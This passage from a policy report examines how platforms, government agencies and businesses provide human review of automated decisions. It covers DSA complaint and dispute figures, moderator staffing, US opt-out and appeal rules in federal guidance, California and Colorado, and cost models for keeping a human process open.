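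Complaint totals can also differ between sources. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, counts 7.0 million complaints to YouTube with a reversal rate of 9.6%, while the Danish figures imply about 409,000 complaints with a reversal rate of 27%. The larger total probably includes complaints about adverts, which YouTube reports separately.

### Whether a person reads the complaint

TikTok has enough moderators to read every complaint, at least briefly. If each complaint took two minutes and a full-time moderator worked 800 hours in six months, 15.4 million complaints would occupy about 640 moderators, or 17% of the total. At ten minutes each, they would occupy about 3,200, or 85%, leaving few to review new posts. Two minutes may be enough to review a short video, but not a suspended account with years of posts.

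The companies' reports don't show whether people or algorithms decide complaints, as Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out. Instagram and Facebook decide complaints much faster than they act on users' reports of illegal content, which suggests that software settles many complaints, with or without a quick human approval. Instagram takes a median of 48 hours to act on reports of illegal content, which it says it processes without automated systems, and a median of 12 minutes to decide complaints. Facebook takes 15 hours for such reports and about one hour for complaints. Deciding whether a post is illegal can be harder than rechecking it against a company rule, and Meta may give complaints a larger team, but these differences probably don't explain such a wide gap.

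That would be no loss to somebody whose photo is back online in 12 minutes. Human review matters more for people whose complaints fail, because a person may never have considered what the software missed. As with insurance appeals, a platform could let AI grant complaints and leave refusals to a person. Reviewing the roughly 8.3 million complaints TikTok refused would take about 350 moderators at two minutes per complaint, or 860 at five minutes, and TikTok already employs enough people to do this.

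Reviewers also need to hear the user's side. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or add supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had changed its appeals tools since the Act took effect. If the Commission is right, even a careful human reviewer would often have only the information the automated system had, like Uber's reviewers in Kraków.

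Ireland's regulator passed dozens of complaints about Meta's appeals to the Commission, and Commission officials spoke of "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*.

A platform can also stop accepting complaints from people who repeatedly make baseless ones. According to Maynard, large platforms imposed 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.5 million of them by YouTube. Suspensions protect reviewers from spammers who contest everything, which AI will make easier to do. But the platform decides which complaints are baseless, and its published figures don't show how often it gets that wrong.

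### Fewer moderators, unevenly spread

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, slightly more than in late 2023, according to Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*. It had 5,807 by December 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, and 3,674 in the second half of 2025. The number fell by 42% in about 18 months. Stricter rules on which moderators a company may count as speaking a language may explain part of the fall, but it is probably too large for them to explain all of it.

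The decline has since stopped. TikTok added 64 moderators in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to 3,738, according to Social Media Today. It removed about 104 million uploads in that period, 94.1% of them without human review. The company can cite its software's accuracy as a reason for employing fewer people, and there is no sign that the cuts delayed complaints, since TikTok still decided half of them within two hours with 42% fewer moderators. If people had carefully read every complaint, a cut of that size should have lengthened the wait, unless TikTok moved staff from other work.

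Some of the teams behind these totals are very small. Meta lists 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish and 1,923 who speak Portuguese, and some of them also handle content from outside the EU. It lists three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. TikTok has four Estonian speakers and no Maltese speakers. It had 27 Danish speakers in 2023 and now has 11.

If Estonians complain to Meta in proportion to their 0.3% share of the EU's population, they would make about 7,500 complaints a month. At two minutes each, these would take 250 hours to review, and three full-time moderators can supply about 400. If one moderator left, the other two would spend 94% of their time on complaints, leaving little for new posts. Some complaints, such as those about nudity, don't require Estonian, and AI can translate the rest. But translation may miss local insults or jokes, the cases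 where a human reviewer would be most useful. The reports don't include moderators' working hours, so the real capacity could be lower than 400 hours.

Some evidence points to moderation errors in smaller languages. The Slovak group digiQ took posts attacking Roma people, migrants and others to an outside dispute body after platforms had left the posts up. Most of the posts were in Slovak. The body disagreed with the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases it could review, compared with 63% of all cases about posts left up. The group chose which posts to contest, so the 84% figure isn't an error rate for Slovak. Still, automated filters had either missed these posts or never assessed them.

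### Winning by default

That outside body was Appeals Centre Europe, which opened in Dublin in late 2024 and is free for users. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content, and its staff check the decision against the platform's own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. If the dispute is about a post that is still online, the centre can often follow the link and review it anyway.

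Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 fell within its scope, and made 10,285 decisions:

- In 7,378 cases (72%), the platform did not supply the content and the user won by default.
- In 1,714 cases (17%), the centre reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision.
- In 1,193 cases (12%), it reviewed the content and agreed with the platform.

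Users therefore won 88% of the decisions, but only 59% of those in which anybody examined the content. Across all outside bodies, large platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes decided in the second half of 2025, by Maynard's count. That figure may also be misleading, because a default ruling shows only that the platform didn't supply the evidence.

Suspended accounts are the largest group of cases and the worst served. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but reviewed fewer than 150, because only the platform has the post that led to the suspension. Some platforms said they couldn't locate the post, and others sent only the user's profile text. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed, so many of the users who won by default might have lost if it had reviewed their cases. Others were surely right, but the rulings they received contained no findings.

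In October 2025 YouTube said it was withholding content because the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to Black Belt News Network. YouTube has since signed an agreement with the centre and begun sending content. Even so, default rulings rose from about two-thirds of users' wins in the centre's first report, according to RTÉ, to 81% in its second.

A win on the merits may not change anything either. TikTok restored a Romanian user's post after the centre found it wasn't hate speech, and Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture about three months after the dispute began. But of the more than 1,000 decisions that three campaign groups, including digiQ, obtained about posts platforms had left up, the centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. It gets no consistent data on the rest of its cases.

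The centre took 65 days on average. That is quicker than a court but a long time for someone who earns a living from a suspended account, especially when the likely result is a default ruling that the platform can ignore.

### If more people complained

The platforms' own complaint channel is clearly surviving despite heavy use. Users contested 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People can reach the channel quickly, and the person or system that decides a complaint can restore the post. It works well as a second look at a decision, but there is much less evidence that it works as a way to reach a human.

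If TikTok did rely on humans to review complaints, it would depend on most users not complaining. Users complained about roughly 6% of its decisions. If they contested half, the platform would receive 129 million complaints in six months, and reading each for two minutes would take about 5,400 full-time moderators, more than it employs for all its EU work. AI that writes complaints could raise the complaint rate, and the cheapest response would be to let AI answer them. The Act's requirement that qualified staff supervise complaint decisions might not prevent that.

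The outside bodies, by contrast, have so far depended on few people using them. They received 14,989 disputes about large platforms in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had refused. If 1% of those refusals led to a dispute, the bodies would have about 276,000 cases, 18 times as many. Demand is rising. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, and it wants platforms to tell users about dispute bodies more clearly, which would bring in still more. Its reviewers are independent and look at the content when they have it. Hiring more of them would shorten the wait, but platforms would still control both the evidence and the outcome.

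## Opt-out rights in US rules on automated decisions

An opt-out keeps software out of a case from the start, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act lets software decide first and lets users complain afterwards. An organisation that offers an opt-out therefore has to run a complete second process, with its own forms and trained staff, for as long as it uses the software.

US officials promised opt-outs in 2022 and have since moved towards appeals. The federal government dropped its general opt-out in 2025, California's rules let a business offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, and Colorado's new law provides only for review after an unfavourable decision.

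### Four months of a federal opt-out

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) was a set of principles with no legal force. One principle was that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate". Whether opting out was appropriate depended on what people could reasonably expect in the circumstances.

The accompanying White House guidance, *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, was more demanding than most of the binding laws in the earlier cases. It recommended that organisations staff the human alternative in proportion to how much a system affects people's lives, and maintain it for as long as the system runs. If a reviewer overruled the machine's decision, the organisation should also undo its effects. Organisations should publish how many people chose a human, along with the average and longest waits.

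One of the guidance's examples shows why reaching a human may not be enough. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she went without pain relief. She found out what had gone wrong, but her doctors were afraid to override the system.

Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for documents that turn such principles into agency procedures. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies run, issued one titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to let people opt out of AI that affected their rights, "where practicable".

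Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI they used solely against fraud or cyberattacks, or in criminal investigations. This was sensible, since fraudsters would opt out of fraud detection if they could, but it meant innocent people could not avoid a system like Michigan's. An agency could also waive the opt-out if a human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency "undue hardship", which the agencies with the fewest staff could have shown most easily.

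OMB's next director, Russell Vought, replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025, four months after the deadline. The new memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), kept human review but dropped the general opt-out.

| | White House, 2022 | OMB, 2024 | Vought, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | "where appropriate" | "where practicable", with exemptions and waivers | only from pilot projects, "when possible" |
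| Human review or appeal | if the system fails or the person contests the result | "where practicable" | "when appropriate" |
| Who had to comply | nobody | federal agencies | federal agencies |

The 2025 memorandum applies to AI that serves as a principal basis for a significant decision, even if a human also takes part. An agency that doesn't follow the required practices must stop using the system. It can waive a practice that would seriously impede critical operations, but it must publish a summary of its reasons and reconfirm the waiver every year.

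However, the memorandum gives the public no rights, so nobody can sue an agency for refusing a review. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by humans. Its provision for human review would probably not apply if a federal agency matched records and averaged incomes as Michigan and Australia did.

### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules bind private businesses, so they don't help anyone dealing with a benefits office. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover "significant decisions", which provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. They don't cover data that businesses use to handle insurance claims, which a separate law governs. Significant decisions include suspending or dismissing a worker, and the rules mention independent contractors, so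 they would probably apply to conduct like Uber's in Europe.

A business must tell people about the technology before using it, describe the human process available to those who opt out, and offer at least two ways to opt out. A cookie banner isn't enough. If somebody opts out after the system has started processing their case, the business must stop within 15 business days and wait a year before asking them to reconsider.

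The opt-out rules set no deadline for the human decision that follows. A business could accept a tenant's opt-out immediately and then take weeks to assess the application. The rules forbid retaliation against people who opt out, so the tenant might argue that a deliberate delay is retaliation. A delay caused by an ordinary staff shortage would be harder to challenge.

A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider what the person appealing submits and have the authority to change the decision. Employers and colleges don't have to offer either option if they use the technology only to assess an applicant's ability and it "works" for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The rules don't define how accurate it must be to "work". A similar exemption covers software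 that assigns work or sets pay. The job seekers in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's experiment valued both appeals and opt-outs, but an employer in California may be able to refuse both.

The rules also don't apply if a human is properly involved in every decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) had also covered technology that substantially helps a human decide. One commenter asked the agency to clarify what counts as human involvement, especially for businesses with few staff. The agency replied that its definition already targeted the riskier uses, those without human involvement. A business whose staff have no time to analyse each case therefore can't count their signatures as human involvement, and must offer an opt-out or an appeal unless another exemption applies.

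Suppose a property company in California receives 100,000 rental applications a year, and its AI rejects 20,000 of them. Assessing an application by hand or handling an appeal takes an hour, and each employee can spend 1,600 hours a year on cases.

| How the company complies | Cases for staff each year | Hours | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human spends ten minutes on every decision | 100,000 | about 16,700 | 11 |
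| 5% of applicants opt out | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4 |
| 10% of refused applicants appeal | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2 |

The company would probably choose appeals, which need half as many staff as the opt-out. Appeals are also more predictable, because applicants can authorise somebody else to opt out for them, and a tenants' union could submit thousands of signed requests in a week. If 20% of applicants opted out, the company would need 13 people. It could then withdraw the opt-out and offer appeals instead.

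Exchanging the opt-out for an appeal would be reasonable for many applicants, because an appeal concentrates staff time on people the AI refused. But unlike an appeal, an opt-out has staff assess ordinary applications from scratch, including good ones, so they keep the skills they need to recognise when the AI is wrong.

These duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), so nobody yet knows how many businesses will choose each option.

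### Colorado provides a review

In one of the White House guidance's examples of a missing human alternative, Colorado's unemployment system required applicants to prove their identity with a smartphone. No human option was readily available, and many people could not get benefits.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before its main duties began. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new law covers housing, jobs, credit, education, healthcare, insurance and public benefits. After an unfavourable decision, a person can ask for their data, correct factual errors and request a meaningful human review. The law adds no opt-out, although a separate Colorado privacy law has let residents opt out of some profiling since 2023.

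Colorado's law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, so an organisation can't avoid it by having an employee make the final choice. The law also defines review well. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. Cigna's batch signatures would not meet that definition, and neither would Uber's reviews if the reviewers saw only what the software had flagged.

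But an organisation owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose the property company operates in Colorado and its two reviewers can handle 3,200 appeals a year, but the number of appeals doubles to 4,000. The company might argue that hiring a third reviewer is not commercially reasonable, although the salary would be tiny compared with what the AI saves. California's AB 1609 uses similar words to excuse companies that answer their phones slowly. In both states, a company that keeps few staff can use the cost of hiring more as part of its defence.

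The state attorney general could narrow this excuse. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that draft rules from August propose detailed standards for meaningful human review. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. The law requires some of the rules by 1 January 2027, when its main duties begin. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

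Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first. The 6 May version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first financial year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That person would have little time to check whether reviewers across the state really consider the evidence.

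The privacy group EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such software, and that people can't sue when a company violates their rights. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* also describes the earlier act as a prime target of the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws.

### Why declining a face scan is cheap

The Transportation Security Administration has let travellers at US airport checkpoints decline a face scan and have an officer check their identity instead. This opt-out avoids most of the cost of a second process because the officer is already there. The White House guidance also noted in 2022 that a person supervises automated identity controls and can help a traveller whom the system misidentifies.

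Suppose a lane handles 150 people an hour and a manual check takes 15 seconds longer than a scan. The lane loses about 22 seconds an hour if one traveller in 100 declines the scan, and seven and a half minutes if one in five does. Other travellers would notice the longer delay, but the airport would still need no separate team or extra training.

Travellers may not feel free to decline the scan even when an officer is available. They have to know about the option, perhaps from a sign they pass while getting out their documents, and then refuse an officer's request while other people wait behind them. A low number of refusals could mean that travellers are happy with the scan, haven't noticed the sign or don't want trouble. Staff could help distinguish these explanations by asking a sample of travellers afterwards whether they knew they could decline.

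If airports replaced the officers with unattended gates, they would then have to pay somebody to wait for the few travellers who decline, just as the property company has to pay for its second process.

### What a little-used process costs

Suppose the property company offers an opt-out and decides to always keep at least four people running it, so that holidays and resignations don't close it. Each person costs $80,000 a year, and training and records cost another $80,000 in total.

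| Share of applicants who opt out | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual cases a year | 20,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Staff | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of staff time used | 96% | 78% | 8% |
| Total cost | $1.12 million | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost per manual case | $56 | $80 | $800 |
| Cost spread over all applications | $11.20 | $4 | $4 |

When the share of applicants who use the manual process falls from 20% to 0.5%, the cost of each manual case rises from $56 to $800, but the company's total bill for the process falls by almost two-thirds. Applicants who never use the process also benefit from it, because they could turn to it if the AI failed or misread an unusual history. Divided among everyone who could use it, the process costs $4 per application. A manager who instead compares $800 with the cost of an automated decision will want to close it.

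The $800 figure also assumes that staff are idle for the 92% of their time not spent on manual cases. If they spent that time on other useful work, such as appeals, the company could charge only 500 hours to the opt-out, at $50 each. With the $80,000 for training and records, this comes to $210 per case. That is still expensive, but a company could reduce it further by using the same records and training for appeals.

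### How a cut in staff reduces demand

Low use of the human option may also result from the company's own staff cuts. Suppose 5,000 applicants a year would choose a human if they didn't have to wait, and each working day of delay deters a fifth of those who remain. Four employees can handle all 5,000.

The company then cuts the team to two, who can handle 3,200 cases. A queue builds until the wait reaches two working days, when enough people have given up on the idea to match the team's capacity:

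5,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3,200

At the next budget, the manager sees that use has fallen by 36% and cuts the team to one person, who can handle 1,600 cases. The wait settles at about five working days. Only 1.6% of applicants now use the process, down from 5%, and the manager can present this as proof that people have come to trust the AI. When the last employee leaves, closing the process looks like a response to falling demand, although just as many people still want a human to decide. HMRC similarly treated the growing use of its online services as a sign that closing its helpline had worked.

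In this example, the remaining employee is busy all year. When few people use a human process, idle staff mean that there is little demand or people don't know about it, while a queue means that it has too few staff. A regulator could distinguish these situations using the figures the White House wanted organisations to publish, which cover both use and waiting times. California's opt-out rules don't require businesses to publish figures on either.

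### Keeping the second process open

A legislature could stop such cuts by setting a minimum number of staff. The White House guidance favoured more staff where the stakes are higher, and the EU's Platform Work Directive requires "sufficient human resources", but neither sets a number. A company could easily meet a minimum with four untrained people. The minimum would work better with a limit on how long people wait for the human decision, because the company in the example reduced demand by making people wait.

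Election law offers some precedent for keeping a small human process open. Many US states use software to compare the signature on a postal ballot with the one on file. According to the White House guidance, at least 24 states require officials to let voters correct a mismatch and have their ballots counted. An election office in those states can't close the process just because few voters need it.

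Sharing staff would reduce the cost far more than any change within one company. If ten property companies each have 500 opt-outs a year, a single team of four could handle all 5,000 for $80 each instead of $800. Even if unfamiliar rules made each case take 20% longer, the team would need 6,000 of its 6,400 hours. The difficulty is that each company would have to accept the team's decision to approve a tenant. The US already pays for shared human help in health insurance, where the government funded organisations to train more than 1,500 "navigators" for 2022 to help people choose a plan and complete the forms. This makes a human easier to reach, but a navigator who only helps with forms can't overturn a refusal.

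A levy on automated decisions could pay for such a team. If 0.5% of cases went to a human, one company would have to pay about $4 on each of its 99,500 automated decisions to fund its own team. If ten companies shared a team, the levy would be about 40 cents per decision. That would hardly matter for a rental application, but it could exceed the cost of an AI answer to a billing question, so the rate would have to vary with the stakes. The government would also have to reserve the money for human teams, because a human channel can otherwise depend on each new budget, as Services Australia's temporary funding shows.

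A public ombudsman could take cases from people whom a company has refused, and would have no reason to protect the company's savings. Appeals Centre Europe ruled for most users by default because platforms did not send it the disputed content, and platforms could ignore its rulings. This suggests that an ombudsman would need the right to see the file and to change the decision. It would also need enough staff of its own, or it too would be slow. Even a fast ombudsman could not replace the company's own process, since a flat may go to somebody else the same week.

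The most useful remedy for a team with too little to do is a random sample of ordinary cases. Suppose the property company adds 2% of all applications, or 2,000 a year, to its 500 opt-outs. Each of the four employees then assesses about 12 applications a week instead of two or three, and the cost per manual case falls from $800 to $160. If the AI gets 1% of its decisions wrong, the sample would also contain about 20 errors. A second person would have to check each disagreement between staff and the AI to see which was right.

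This practice might not be enough to keep up the staff's skills, since the colonoscopy studies gave conflicting results on how quickly skill fades. Random routing could also be unfair to applicants who wanted a quick automated answer and got a slower human one. The company could avoid most of this unfairness by releasing the AI's approvals at once and having staff assess those cases afterwards for practice. Applicants in the sample whom the AI had marked for refusal would wait for a human decision, and some would get the flat as a result.
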